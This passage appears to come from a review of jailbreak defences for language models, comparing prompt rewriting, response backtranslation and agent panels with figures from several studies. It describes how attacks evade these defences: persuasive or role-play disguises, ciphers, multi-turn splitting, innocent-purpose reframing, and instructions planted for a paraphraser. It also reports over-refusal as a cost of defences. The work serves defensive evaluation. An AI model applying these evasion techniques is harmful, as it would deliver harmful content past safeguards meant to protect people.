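Hu and Hooi also tested AegisLLM on Qwen2.5-7B. Its attack success rates were 1% for DeepInception (3.5% with the rule memory), 4% for CodeChameleon (1.4%), 2% for ReNeLLM (1.1%) and 1% for FlipAttack (0.4%). These results are close, so a lasting memory of past attacks added little to a panel that was already strong. Hu and Hooi say that AegisLLM retains nothing between interactions. This seems to conflict with Cai and colleagues' claim that it improves over time, unless it improves only when someone reruns the optimisation.

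A second measure counts an attack as successful whenever the answer lacks a standard refusal phrase. On this measure, FlipAttack succeeded 61% of the time against AegisLLM and 1.0% against the rule memory, but GPT-4o Mini rated nearly all of those AegisLLM answers harmless. The measure also favors the rule memory because its firm refusals must open with a set apology. Hu and Hooi sensibly treat the judge's scores as their main result.

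The memory had a modest effect on ordinary tasks. Accuracy on general-knowledge questions and school maths fell by at most 2.3 percentage points and rose slightly in one case. The effect on borderline questions was larger. On XSTest, Qwen2.5-7B refused 3.6% of the harmless prompts with an empty memory and 9.6% after the system had learned from all four attacks.

The abstract nevertheless says that over-refusal doesn't increase as the memory grows. Hu and Hooi attribute the increase to the first agent, which mislabels phrases such as "kill a process" as attacks. But this error does no harm when the memory is empty, because there is no rule to trigger, and it can harm honest users more as the system learns more rules.

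The abstract also claims robustness against an adaptive attack that combines several disguises to avoid triggering the rules, but the paper gives no success rate for that attack. The framework required 3.07 times as many model calls and 1.43 times as much time as an undefended model.

Other recent systems learn at a different point. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) has one agent that checks prompts and another that checks answers. If the second catches a jailbreak that the first missed, the system stores the prompt as a candidate for its collection of known attacks. It also searches periodically for new research on jailbreaks. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (2026) describes three agents that work behind a safety filter in live use. When they confirm a new type of jailbreak or a category of harm that the filter doesn't cover, they produce and test an updated filter.

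*CoopGuard* (2026) defends against attacks that span several rounds. One agent estimates the risk from the conversation so far and stalls, a second writes decoy answers, a third records evidence of the attack, and a fourth coordinates them. *Stateful Cooperative Agents Safeguarding LLMs Against Evolving Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026) uses the same four roles and lets the coordinator monitor, delay, misdirect, refuse or escalate. Decoys could deprive an attacker of the feedback that methods like PAIR rely on. They also make a false alarm more serious, because an honest user may believe the decoy when, after a refusal, they would know to rephrase the question or look elsewhere.

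## Which attacks survive purification, and why

Purification fails when an attack breaks one of the assumptions behind it. Rewriting a prompt works only if the disguise depends on exact wording and the rewriter treats the prompt as text to rewrite. Inferring the request works only if the harm shows in the model's answer or in a summary of what the user wants. Both approaches also require the target model to refuse the request in its plain form.

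### Disguises that don't depend on exact wording

Persuasive arguments and role-plays survive a faithful paraphrase because they are part of the prompt's meaning. A rewriter that preserves honest users' meaning more accurately also preserves more of these disguises. In Wang and colleagues' tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, paraphrasing stopped only 38% of PAP's persuasive prompts.

Some newer models already resist attacks that rely on exact wording. Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten undefended models. Against o1-mini, OpenAI's 2024 reasoning model, LLM-Adaptive, which optimises part of its prompt, never succeeded, and BON, which makes small random edits to the text, succeeded 3.5% of the time. But ReNeLLM's reworded scenarios succeeded 68.5% of the time. The three rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet were 5.0%, 4.5% and 79.5%. On models like these, a paraphraser would mostly disrupt attacks that already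 fail.

The pattern has exceptions in both directions. LLM-Adaptive still succeeded 95.0% of the time against Qwen3-235B, so breaking up fragile wording could protect that model a great deal. PAP's persuasive prompts succeeded only 10.0% of the time against o1-mini, so a disguise that survives rewriting may still fail against the target model.

Filters that read the prompt for signs of harm have a similar weakness. On Mistral-7B, Llama Guard removed 97.8% of BON's successes but only 33.4% of PAP's and 24.5% of PAIR's. Hidden State Guard, which reads a model's internal states, removed all of PAP's. Persuasive prompts apparently change those states in a detectable way even when their text looks acceptable. A defence that only rewrites the text doesn't use this signal.

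Long prompts also cause trouble for simple filters. In *Analysis of LLMs Against Prompt Injection and Jailbreak Attacks*, Jaiswal, Pratap and colleagues (2026) tested five lightweight defences on six open models of 1 to 4 billion parameters. Their 74 prompts combined role-play, attempts to override earlier instructions and multi-step reasoning. The weakest defence was an input filter that matched known phrases and patterns. With this filter, Llama 3.2 3B still gave harmful answers to about 42% of the prompts. With a vote over several answers to the same unaltered prompt, the rate of harmful answers was about 13% to 15% on two of the smaller models.

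In the best defence that Jaiswal and colleagues tested, DeepSeek-R1 reviewed each answer. This defence reduced the jailbreak success rate to about 9.5% on Llama 3.2 1B and to zero on two other models, so their conclusion that long, reasoning-heavy prompts consistently bypass such defences is too strong in this case. Qwen3 4B, one of the two models with a zero rate, had completed none of the 73 jailbreak prompts in an earlier test without defences, so its zero may partly reflect a failure to answer at all. The defended tests also used harder prompts than the undefended tests, which makes it impossible to tell how much each defence helped.

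None of the five defences rewrote the prompt. A rewriter wouldn't need to recognise known phrases, but a long narrative gives it more material to carry over into the new prompt. This is consistent with Ji and colleagues' finding that summaries protected Vicuna better than paraphrases.

### Rewriters that obey the prompt

A language model that rewrites prompts has also learned to follow instructions, so it may follow any that the prompts contain. *Testing the Limits of Jailbreaking Defenses with the Purple Problem* (Kim, Kotha and Raghunathan, 2024) shows how much damage this can do.

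Kim and colleagues note that a defence can fail because its definition of harm is wrong or because it doesn't enforce a good definition. Ordinary jailbreak tests mix the two causes, because people disagree about what counts as harmful. The study therefore defines an output as unsafe if, and only if, it contains the word "purple", with or without a capital letter. This definition leaves no room for disagreement, so any failure must come from enforcement.

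They had ChatGPT write 3,552 questions whose answers might involve the word, and kept 285 of them for testing. The questions covered 17 topics, including science, history and sport. The target models were Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B-Chat and a version of the original Llama-7B trained to follow instructions. Without any defence, the three models avoided the word in only 10.9% to 15.1% of their answers.

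The researchers then trained each model with direct preference optimisation, a method that shows a model pairs of answers and makes it more likely to produce the preferred one. Afterwards, all three models avoided the word on every test question. When asked what red and blue make, the trained Llama model described a colour between the two without naming it.

After this training, the models avoided the word at most 3.5% of the time when GCG suffixes were attached to the questions. Further training on prompts with suffixes brought the rate back to 100%, even for suffixes the models hadn't seen. But when the researchers optimised new suffixes against the retrained models, the rate fell to between 0% and 8.7%. The new attack took more computation. On the Llama model, the suffix grew from 100 to 300 tokens and the search from 500 to 2,300 steps.

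Kim and colleagues next added three input defences to the models that had received the first round of training. One had ChatGPT paraphrase the prompt, another placed four example refusals before it, and the third rejected prompts with high perplexity. Each cell in the table gives the percentage of attacks blocked, first for ordinary GCG suffixes and then for the best defence-aware attack.

| Target model | Paraphrase | Example refusals | Perplexity filter |
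|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B, instruction-tuned | 100.0 / 10.2 | 0.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Vicuna-7B | 100.0 / 37.5 | 100.0 / 6.7 | 100.0 / 6.7 |
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 99.6 / 17.9 | 1.8 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 24.2 |

Paraphrasing looked like an almost perfect defence until attackers planned for it. The defence-aware prompts included an instruction to the paraphraser, ChatGPT, which followed it and left the suffix intact. Jain and colleagues had also made a paraphraser output a chosen string, but their attack needed full access to the paraphraser. Kim and colleagues controlled the paraphraser with ordinary language alone, although they needed access to the target model's internals to find the suffix.

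The perplexity filter failed for a different reason. Padding the attack prompts with ordinary text lowered their average perplexity, and nearly all of them then had lower perplexity than any of the harmless questions.

Kim and colleagues infer from these results that attackers can always exploit the gap between what an input defence checks and what makes an output unsafe, because the defence never checks the output. Three broken defences support this but don't prove that it is always true. The paraphrase result also depends on a rewriter that follows instructions in the text. Random character changes don't involve following instructions, and a translation system is more likely to translate an instruction than to carry it out. A developer could tell a chat model to ignore instructions in the prompt, but the study didn't test this, and the model would still receive conflicting instructions.

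The exact percentages may not carry over to real jailbreaks. The experiment left out the refusals that Jain and colleagues sometimes got from their paraphraser, because questions about the colour purple contain nothing for a paraphraser to refuse. On the other hand, the target models had received thousands of examples about a single forbidden word, and real definitions of harm are much harder to learn.

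Output filtering does pass the test, because a program that searches each answer for "purple" and withholds any that contain it will never fail. Kim and colleagues argue that researchers should compare other defences with output filtering. They also tried it on DecodingTrust, a safety benchmark that counts an answer as toxic if Perspective API, an automated scoring service, rates it above 0.5. The share of toxic answers ranged from 32.0% to 92.1% across five models. Filtering with the same service reduced every rate to zero and did not lower the models' scores on SQuAD, a reading-comprehension test.

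The zeros were guaranteed, however, because the filter and the benchmark used the same score. They don't show whether that score defines harm well, and an output filter depends on that definition. When Kim and colleagues filtered answers with the classifier from HarmBench instead, it rejected 64.3% of one model's answers to harmless SQuAD questions, and the model's score fell from 51.7% to 16.8%. Output filtering also delays the answer.

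Response backtranslation also starts from the output, and it relies on the target model's refusals instead of a written definition. But an attacker can try to make the inferred request look innocent.

### Answers and intentions that look harmless

A cipher can hide a harmful request from a rewriter. If the target model replies in the same cipher, the cipher can also hide the harm from a back-translation model, which tries to infer the request from the reply. The attack works only if the target model can decode the cipher better than the defence can.

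*SoK: Systematizing LLM Prompt Security* (Hong, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which compares six hosted models and five small open ones, shows how important that skill is. CodeChameleon's encrypted prompts got harmful answers from Claude Sonnet 4 68.0% of the time and from GPT-4.1 94.0% of the time. When the same requests were written plainly, the two models answered only 1.0% and 12.0% of them.

Encoding or otherwise transforming the prompt often backfired on the small open models. Across five such attacks, these models gave a harmful answer to the plain request but not to the disguised one in 24.1% of cases, compared with 4.7% for the hosted models. Hong and colleagues attribute much of the difference to prompts that the smaller models failed to understand. A developer who uses a small rewriter or intent extractor to save money therefore risks choosing one that can't read a prompt the larger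 target model reads easily.

Hong and colleagues also measured how much of an attack's success remained after a defence, averaged over five defences including response backtranslation and SmoothLLM. On the hosted models, encoded and transformed prompts kept 44.8% of their original success, prompts that split up the request or concealed its purpose kept 36.6%, and attacks that used another language model to search for prompts kept 47.5%. The differences between these groups are not reliable, since some of the study's group comparisons reversed when the researchers left out a single attack. The averages include filters as well as purification, so they show only that all three kinds of attack often survive a typical external defence.

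An attacker can claim an innocent purpose for a request instead of encoding it. For example, they might ask for a phishing email and say it is for staff training. An intent extractor that accepts the stated purpose will summarize the request as harmless. A model that infers the request from the answer could make the same mistake if the answer reads like training material.

*Verifying Intent and Harm* (Thota, Lei and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such reframing on a defensive panel of agents. One agent assesses the intent behind the prompt and another assesses the harm in the answer. They read each other's assessments and may revise their own, then a judge decides whether the user receives the answer. The intent agent does much the same job as the extraction step in SAID, though the panel doesn't rewrite prompts.

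The researchers assumed an attacker who knows how the panel divides its work but can't see its instructions or internal messages. GPT-5-Mini rewrote harmful prompts to make them look educational, defensive or research-related, which produced 8,413 prompts across 18 test settings. Another model checked that each rewrite kept its harmful aim. It agreed with human reviewers on 91.7% of a sample of 1,000.

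| Defence | Attack success after reframing (%) |
|---|---|
| Intent analyst only | 28.6 |
| One model reasoning step by step | 21.9 |
| Harm analyst only | 16.4 |
| Block if either analyst objects | 9.6 |
| Full panel | 7.3 |

Before the reframing, the full panel had let through 4.1% of attacks and the single model 12.8%. The intent analyst alone did worst, as one would expect when the attack targets judgements of intent. Blocking an answer whenever either analyst objected protected almost as well as the full panel, but in a separate test this rule wrongly flagged 22.1% of harmless cases, against 6.2% for the panel. When the attacker also added justifications aimed at the judge, the share of attacks the panel let through rose to 8.9%.

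These figures probably understate what a determined attacker could do, because GPT-5-Mini rewrote the prompts without seeing how the panel responded to them. Defence-aware PAIR, which had such feedback, removed far more of response backtranslation's protection on Vicuna.

Thota and colleagues also tested versions of the panel that saw only the prompt or only the answer. They scored each version with F1, which ranges from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed attacks and false alarms. On jailbreaks, the prompt-only version scored 0.912 and the answer-only version 0.887. On malicious code, the answer-only version did better, scoring 0.889 against 0.821. The panel that saw both scored highest, with 0.961 on jailbreaks and 0.927 on malicious code. Since the answer is not always the better place to look for harm, these results weaken the case for hiding the prompt from a panel, as AutoDefense does.

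An attacker can also hide a request by splitting it over several turns. Each message may be a plain, harmless question, so a rewriter that cleans one message at a time has nothing to remove. The latest answer may also contain only a small part of what the attacker has collected. Xu and colleagues suggest that models are vulnerable to this attack because their safety training consists mainly of short, single-turn exchanges.

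In Xu and colleagues' tests, the success rate of a multi-turn attack called ActorBreaker ranged from 25.0% against Gemini 2.0 Flash to 79.5% against Qwen2.5-7B. They tried five defences against it on Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, and none removed more than 65% of its successes on either model. Hidden State Guard, which had stopped every PAP prompt, removed only 31.8% of ActorBreaker's successes on Mistral and 45.5% on Llama. None of the five is a purification defence, and Hong and colleagues' comparison, which includes response backtranslation, covers only single-turn attacks. ActorBreaker's survival rate against purification is therefore uncertain, but there is little reason to expect a method that handles each message separately to do better.

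A defence can look at the whole conversation. Thota and colleagues gave their panel the full history of each exchange in MOCHA, a collection of malicious coding requests spread over several turns. Only 4.9% of the attacks got through, rising to 8.7% after reframing. The panel keeps no memory between sessions, so an attacker could still spread a request over several conversations. A purifier would have a harder task, because it would need to condense the history into a single request without distorting what an honest user had been discussing.

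### Requests that the target model would answer anyway

Models differ widely in how often they refuse a harmful request in plain form. Hong and colleagues tested 100 such requests on eleven models, first in plain form and then under 16 attacks, with no defence. The table gives the percentage of harmful answers for eight of the models.

| Target model | Plain requests | Average over 16 attacks | Most successful attack |
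|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.0 | 4.7 | 41.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1.0 | 11.0 | 68.0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.0 | 9.2 | 36.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 12.0 | 38.9 | 94.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 14.0 | 44.0 | 97.0 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 20.0 | 49.2 | 91.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.0 | 39.4 | 90.0 |
| Ministral-8B | 55.2 | 24.8 | 71.0 |

The researchers chose half of the requests because models often answered them in a preliminary test, and the other half because models rarely did. The percentages are useful for comparing models but don't show how often a model would answer a typical harmful request.

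For GPT-4.1, a rewriter that always recovered the plain request would reduce the average rate of harmful answers from 38.9% to 12.0%. For Llama-3.1-8B, it would barely change the average but would still help against the strongest attack. For Ministral-8B, it would raise the average from 24.8% to 55.2%, because many of the disguises had confused the model. Response backtranslation, as Wang and colleagues designed it, avoids this problem because it uses the inferred request only as a test.

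A rewrite can also make a model answer a request that it had refused. When SmoothLLM altered undisguised harmful requests, 11.3% of the open models' answers changed from safe to harmful, compared with 2.3% for hosted models. SmoothLLM's random errors may have weakened the models' refusals. Jain and colleagues suspected that unusual tokens have a similar effect.

Response backtranslation cut the average attack success rate from 26.5% to 4.6% on the hosted models and from 37.9% to 10.3% on the open models. The higher remaining rate on the open models fits the premise that the defence works by exposing the plain request, since those models also answered more plain requests (36.0% on average, compared with 10.3% for the hosted models). But if the defence worked only that way, one might expect more than 10.3% of attacks to survive on models that answer 36.0% of plain requests. The instruction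 to infer the most harmful possible request may account for some of this gap. The defence also cut the open models' accuracy on harmless multiple-choice questions by 58.7 percentage points, so it may have stopped some harmful answers by making answers worse in general.

A borderline request may have no disguise to remove. Thota and colleagues cite earlier work in which commercial models produced working phishing websites and emails without a jailbreak. The harm depends on what the user does with the text, and the same request could come from a criminal or a security trainer. If the rewriter restates the request accurately, the model will answer it as before. To make the model refuse, a developer has to change its training or add a stricter check, and either change would probably turn away some trainers too.

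## What independent comparisons show about protection and cost

Most results so far come from the people who designed the defence. They also chose the attacks, the target models and the settings of the rival methods, and those choices can unintentionally favour a new method. Independent comparisons are a useful check, but few include purification.

### Who tested what

In the largest comparison, *PandaGuard*, Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) built the panda-guard software and used it to run 19 attacks on 49 models. The two systematisation papers, by Hong and colleagues and by Xu and colleagues, test fewer models but report more detail on each defence.

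| | Shen and colleagues | Hong and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target models | 49 | 11 | 10, of which 2 in the defence tests |
| Attacks | 19 | 20 | 13 |
| Defences tested | 9 | 9 | 5 |
| Rewriting or backtranslation methods reported | Paraphrasing, semantic smoothing | Response backtranslation, SmoothLLM | None |
| What counts as a successful attack | A judge model gives the top score of 10 | GPT-4.1 Mini calls the answer potentially harmful, without seeing the request | GPT-4o scores the answer, and people settle disagreements with Llama Guard |

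Each comparison leaves out something important. Hong and colleagues didn't test paraphrasing. Xu and colleagues list SmoothLLM and AutoDefense in their survey of defences but tested neither. The documentation of PandaGuard's `panda_guard.role.defenses` package includes a response backtranslation module based on Wang and colleagues' method, but the benchmark used only nine of the software's 12 defences, and the paper's main discussion of results doesn't mention backtranslation.

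Hong and colleagues' study tests the newest models in the three comparisons, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. Both date from late 2025, so none of the comparisons covers a model released in 2026.

For hosted models, "no defence" means only that the researchers added none. The developer may already screen or alter prompts on its own servers, and an outside test can't separate the effects of those steps from those of the model's training. Xu and colleagues list guardrails among the known safety measures of o1-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

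### Paraphrasing across many models

Shen and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B both to write attack prompts and to run any defence that needs a helper model. This makes the comparison fairer, because a paraphraser could otherwise look like a better method just by using a stronger model. It also means the attackers had only a small model to help them.

Every defence reduced the attack success rate, typically by a third to a half. Paraphrasing and semantic smoothing were among the most protective. Smoothing used up to five times as many tokens as the undefended model, and some of the stronger defences reduced answer quality on AlpacaEval by up to 25%. A perplexity filter preserved quality but protected less. Shen and colleagues call paraphrasing "a practical middle ground".

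That verdict depends on the attacks tested. The most successful were a random-search attack that optimises part of its prompt (24% on average), the AIM role-play template (15%) and an attack that puts the request into the past tense (13%). The first two rely on particular text, which a paraphraser has a fair chance of disrupting. In their "purple" experiment, Kim and colleagues found that paraphrasing is much weaker when the attacker plans for it.

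The benefit also depends on the target model. Without any defence, the attacks succeeded less than 3% of the time against GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, but more than 20% of the time against DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-1.7B. A paraphraser in front of GPT-4o would stop at most three in a hundred of these attacks, and it could worsen the answer to any harmless prompt.

The past-tense attack also raises a problem for semantic smoothing, because one of Ji and colleagues' seven rewrites puts all the verbs into the past tense, which can turn a request that a model refuses into one that it answers. In Hong and colleagues' tests, six hosted models gave harmful answers to 10.3% of plain requests and 19.0% of past-tense versions. A single rewrite would probably have a smaller effect, because the attack could try several versions of each request.

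### Response backtranslation beside other defences

Hong and colleagues tested five defences on the six hosted models, using 100 harmful requests and 16 attacks. Attacks that search for a prompt ran their search against the defended system, which is a harder test than reusing old prompts. To measure the effect on honest users, they used 100 multiple-choice questions and 200 open-ended prompts with detailed instructions.

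The table gives their results and the calculated accuracy the models would have had if extra refusals had been the only cause of lost accuracy.

| Defence | Attack success (%) | Extra refusals on multiple-choice questions (points) | Accuracy expected from refusals alone (%) | Measured accuracy (%) | Time per run (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | – | – | 89.2 | – |
| Output filter | 2.7 | 68.0 | 28.5 | 28.6 | 9.1 |
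| Response backtranslation | 4.6 | 5.3 | 84.5 | 10.7 | 15.1 |
| Input filter | 9.9 | 15.0 | 75.8 | 20.2 | 5.6 |
| JailGuard | 16.5 | 20.0 | 71.4 | 71.0 | 79.9 |
| SmoothLLM, ten copies | 22.8 | 0.0 | 89.2 | 86.4 | 104.4 |

The output filter's first place means little because, by default, the filter blocks any answer in which it finds no refusal phrase, including many ordinary helpful answers. It also blocks answers containing words such as "illegal" or "virus". A trained safety classifier would behave very differently.

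Response backtranslation ranked second for protection, but accuracy fell from 89.2% to 10.7%, below the 25% expected from random guessing on four-option questions. On the open-ended prompts, the two measures of how well the models followed instructions fell by 51.9 and 60.0 percentage points, while refusals rose by only 2.6 points.

These losses don't fit Wang and colleagues' design, in which the user receives either a refusal or the model's original answer. They measured only a small drop in quality on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Hong and colleagues' version may have returned the answer to the inferred request instead, since their list of settings includes "returns transformed response when configured". If a model answers a multiple-choice question with "B", nobody could work out the question from that letter, so the second answer would be useless.

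Another result supports this explanation. With the defence in place, 3.2% of plain requests to the open models changed from a safe answer to a harmful one, which the original method can't cause. The models ran with settings that should give the same answer each time, so chance is an unlikely cause. The 4.6% attack success rate was therefore probably measured on a variant of response backtranslation, and the original might protect more or less than the variant does.

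### Replacing the prompt or only testing it

Hong and colleagues' results show why it matters whether a defence replaces the prompt or only uses a new version as a test. Suppose an undefended model answers a share a of harmless questions correctly, and a test wrongly refuses a share f of them. If the test is equally likely to refuse easy and hard questions, the accuracy of the defended model is

a × (1 − f)

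Every question that passes the test gets the same answer as it would without the defense. JailGuard works roughly this way. It creates eight variants of the prompt, compares the model's answers to them and treats large differences as a sign of attack. Based on its extra refusals, the expected accuracy was 71.4%, and the measured accuracy was 71.0%.

A defence that replaces the prompt can damage every answer, including answers to plainly harmless prompts. When Hong and colleagues ran response backtranslation, refusals explained about five points of the loss in accuracy but not the other 74. The input filter has a similar gap between lost accuracy and refusals because it replaces many prompts with the word "[REDACTED]". Yung and colleagues' translation defence did less damage of this kind, but it still made GPT-4 worse at school maths.

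Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern, although they tested no purification method. Llama Guard and Hidden State Guard, which only accept or reject, had little or no effect on accuracy in maths and logic. Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, lowered accuracy because it sometimes changed correct ones. It also stopped only 12.0% of PAIR's otherwise successful attacks on Mistral and 14.9% on Llama.

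A test still causes over-refusal. JailGuard refused an extra 26.4% of the open-ended prompts, which would make a general-purpose assistant very frustrating to use.

PrimeGuard, which assesses a prompt's intent and risk before the model answers, had the best balance of protection and performance in Hong and colleagues' study. They ran it only on the five open models, where it cut the attack success rate from 37.9% to 6.9% and reduced accuracy by 4.0 points. On the same models, response backtranslation protected slightly less and reduced accuracy far more. PrimeGuard reduced performance more on the open-ended prompts, where the two measures fell by 11.7 and 9.9 points.

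SmoothLLM's results suggest that adding random typing errors to prompts now gives less protection but also reduces accuracy less. At the same setting, SmoothLLM lowered Vicuna's accuracy by more than 40 points in Ji and colleagues' test of physical reasoning, but the hosted models tested by Hong and colleagues lost only 2.8 points on multiple-choice questions. The tests differ, but newer models seem much better at reading misspelt text. This helps honest users, but it also helps attackers, because the models can still read their disguised requests after the errors are added.

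Multiple-choice tests can miss some of the harm a defence does to a model's performance. On the open models, SmoothLLM raised multiple-choice accuracy by 1.4 points but lowered scores on the two open-ended measures by 13.0 and 13.9 points.

### Extra calls and waiting time

The number of extra model calls is easier to compare across studies than running time, which depends on hardware and answer length. The counts below follow from the procedures described in earlier sections.

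| Defence | Extra work for one prompt | When the user waits | Harmless prompts that pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| One paraphrase | 1 model call | Before the answer starts | Model answers the paraphrase |
| Translation through three languages | 4 translations | Before the answer starts | Model answers the translated text |
| Semantic smoothing, ten copies | 29 model calls | Until the vote is complete | User gets an answer to one of the rewrites |
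| Response backtranslation, original design | Up to 2 model calls | After the first answer is complete | Answer unchanged |
| SAID, short prompt | 2 model calls | Before the answer starts | Answer unchanged |
| AutoDefense, three agents | At least 3 model calls | After the answer is complete | Answer unchanged |

These calls differ in length, and some can run in parallel, so the counts are only a rough guide to cost and delay.

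The defences in Xu and colleagues' study give an idea of the overhead of alternatives to purification. A safety reminder added 87 tokens per prompt. Llama Guard added 636 tokens and 0.82 seconds, and needed about 15 gigabytes of extra memory. Aligner added 2,279 tokens and almost 30 seconds, which shows how many more tokens and how much more time it can take to rewrite a long text than to classify it.

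### Why results from different papers can't be ranked

Ranking defences by the lowest attack success rate reported in each paper can be misleading. In *GuidedBench*, a review of 37 jailbreak studies, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) warn that existing evaluation systems lack criteria specific to each harmful request and have led to misleading conclusions about how well attacks work. The same problem affects defences, because researchers measure them by how often attacks still succeed.

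Methods for judging whether an attack succeeded can agree only slightly more often than chance would predict. Shen and colleagues compared a rule that looks for refusal phrases with three judge models and found Cohen's kappa values between 0.071 and 0.126, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means complete agreement. The rule counted far more attacks as successful than the judge models did.

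A judge's verdict on an answer can also depend on what else the judge is given. Hong and colleagues ran the HarmBench classifier twice on the same answers, which were produced by ABJAttack, an attack that disguises a request as the analysis of a character profile. When the classifier was given the attack prompt with each answer, it marked 83.0% to 94.0% of the answers as harmful, depending on which model had helped to write the prompts. When it was given the plain request instead, it marked only 3.0% to 18.0% as harmful. The study's main judge, which was given only the answers, marked 27.0% to 61.0% as harmful.

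Neither version of the classifier is clearly right. A judge that sees the attack prompt may label an innocent answer harmful, while one that sees the plain request instead may miss harm expressed in the attack's disguised terms. In the notation used earlier, J(S0, M(S)) makes more sense if the attacker wants an answer to exactly S0, but it can understate the danger if a similar answer would also be useful to the attacker.

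Xu and colleagues compared several judges with human labels on 300 examples. A panel of judge models estimated the attack success rate to within 0.34 percentage points. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points, and a simple yes-or-no prompt by 11.66. Differences this large could easily reverse the ranking of two defences from different papers.

A model's measured resistance to an attack can also depend on which harmful requests are tested. Xu and colleagues repeated their attacks with a new set of requests that overlapped little with HarmBench. The success rate of PAP, which uses persuasion, rose from 10.0% to 48.0% against o1-mini, while ReNeLLM's fell from 79.5% to 36.0% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

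Attacks with the same name can also differ greatly in strength. PAIR succeeded 54.0% of the time against DeepSeek-V3 in Xu and colleagues' study, but averaged only 10.0% across six hosted models, including DeepSeek-V3, in Hong and colleagues' tests. Plain requests succeeded 10.3% of the time in those tests, so PAIR's disguise had almost no effect, and stopping that version of PAIR is weak evidence that a defence can remove a disguise. Similarly, ABJAttack's success rate against Qwen3-8B ranged from 27.0% to 61.0%, depending on which model helped write its prompts.

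Only some studies use defence-aware attacks, which reduced response backtranslation's defence success rate on Vicuna from 94% to 56%. A defence that scores 90% on an easy test can therefore be weaker than one that scores 60% on a hard test.

### How much a test with 50 requests can tell

Even within one paper, small samples leave a lot of uncertainty. The 56% figure means that response backtranslation stopped attacks on 28 of 50 requests. For an observed proportion p and n requests, the Wilson formula gives this 95% interval for the underlying rate:

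(p + c²/2n ± c√(p(1 − p)/n + c²/4n²)) / (1 + c²/n), with c = 1.96

A rate of 56% in a sample of 50 has a 95% confidence interval of about 42% to 69%. Even the lower end is far above the 4% for paraphrasing in the same test.

The comparison on GPT-3.5 Turbo is much less clear. There, response backtranslation stopped 76% of defence-aware PAIR attacks and paraphrasing stopped 64%, or 38 and 32 of the 50 requests. If the two samples are treated as independent, the difference divided by its standard error is

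z = (0.76 − 0.64) / √(0.70 × 0.30 × (1/50 + 1/50)) ≈ 1.3

where 0.70 is the average of the two rates. A value above 1.96 would usually count as evidence of a real difference, so this one is within the range of chance.

Both defences faced the same 50 requests, so the samples weren't independent. A paired test would use only the requests on which the defences gave different results. If response backtranslation had stopped six attacks that paraphrasing missed, and paraphrasing had stopped none that backtranslation missed, the probability of a difference that large occurring by chance would be about 3%. If the split had been ten to four, the probability would be about 18%. The two overall percentages are the same in both cases, so researchers need to publish the result for each request.

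Hong and colleagues paired their results by request and combined many models and attacks, so they could detect much smaller average effects. For GradSafe, a defence that examines a model's gradients, they estimate a reduction of 1.3 percentage points, with a 95% interval of 0.4 to 2.2. The interval accounts for the choice of requests but treats the models and attacks as fixed, so it doesn't show how the defence would perform against a new attack.

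Repeating an experiment can also change the result. In three runs with the same 100 requests, GPT-Fuzz's success rate against Qwen3-8B protected by SmoothLLM averaged 60.7%, with a standard deviation of 4.2 points. A study with independent samples would need roughly 225 requests per defence to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as that between 76% and 64%.
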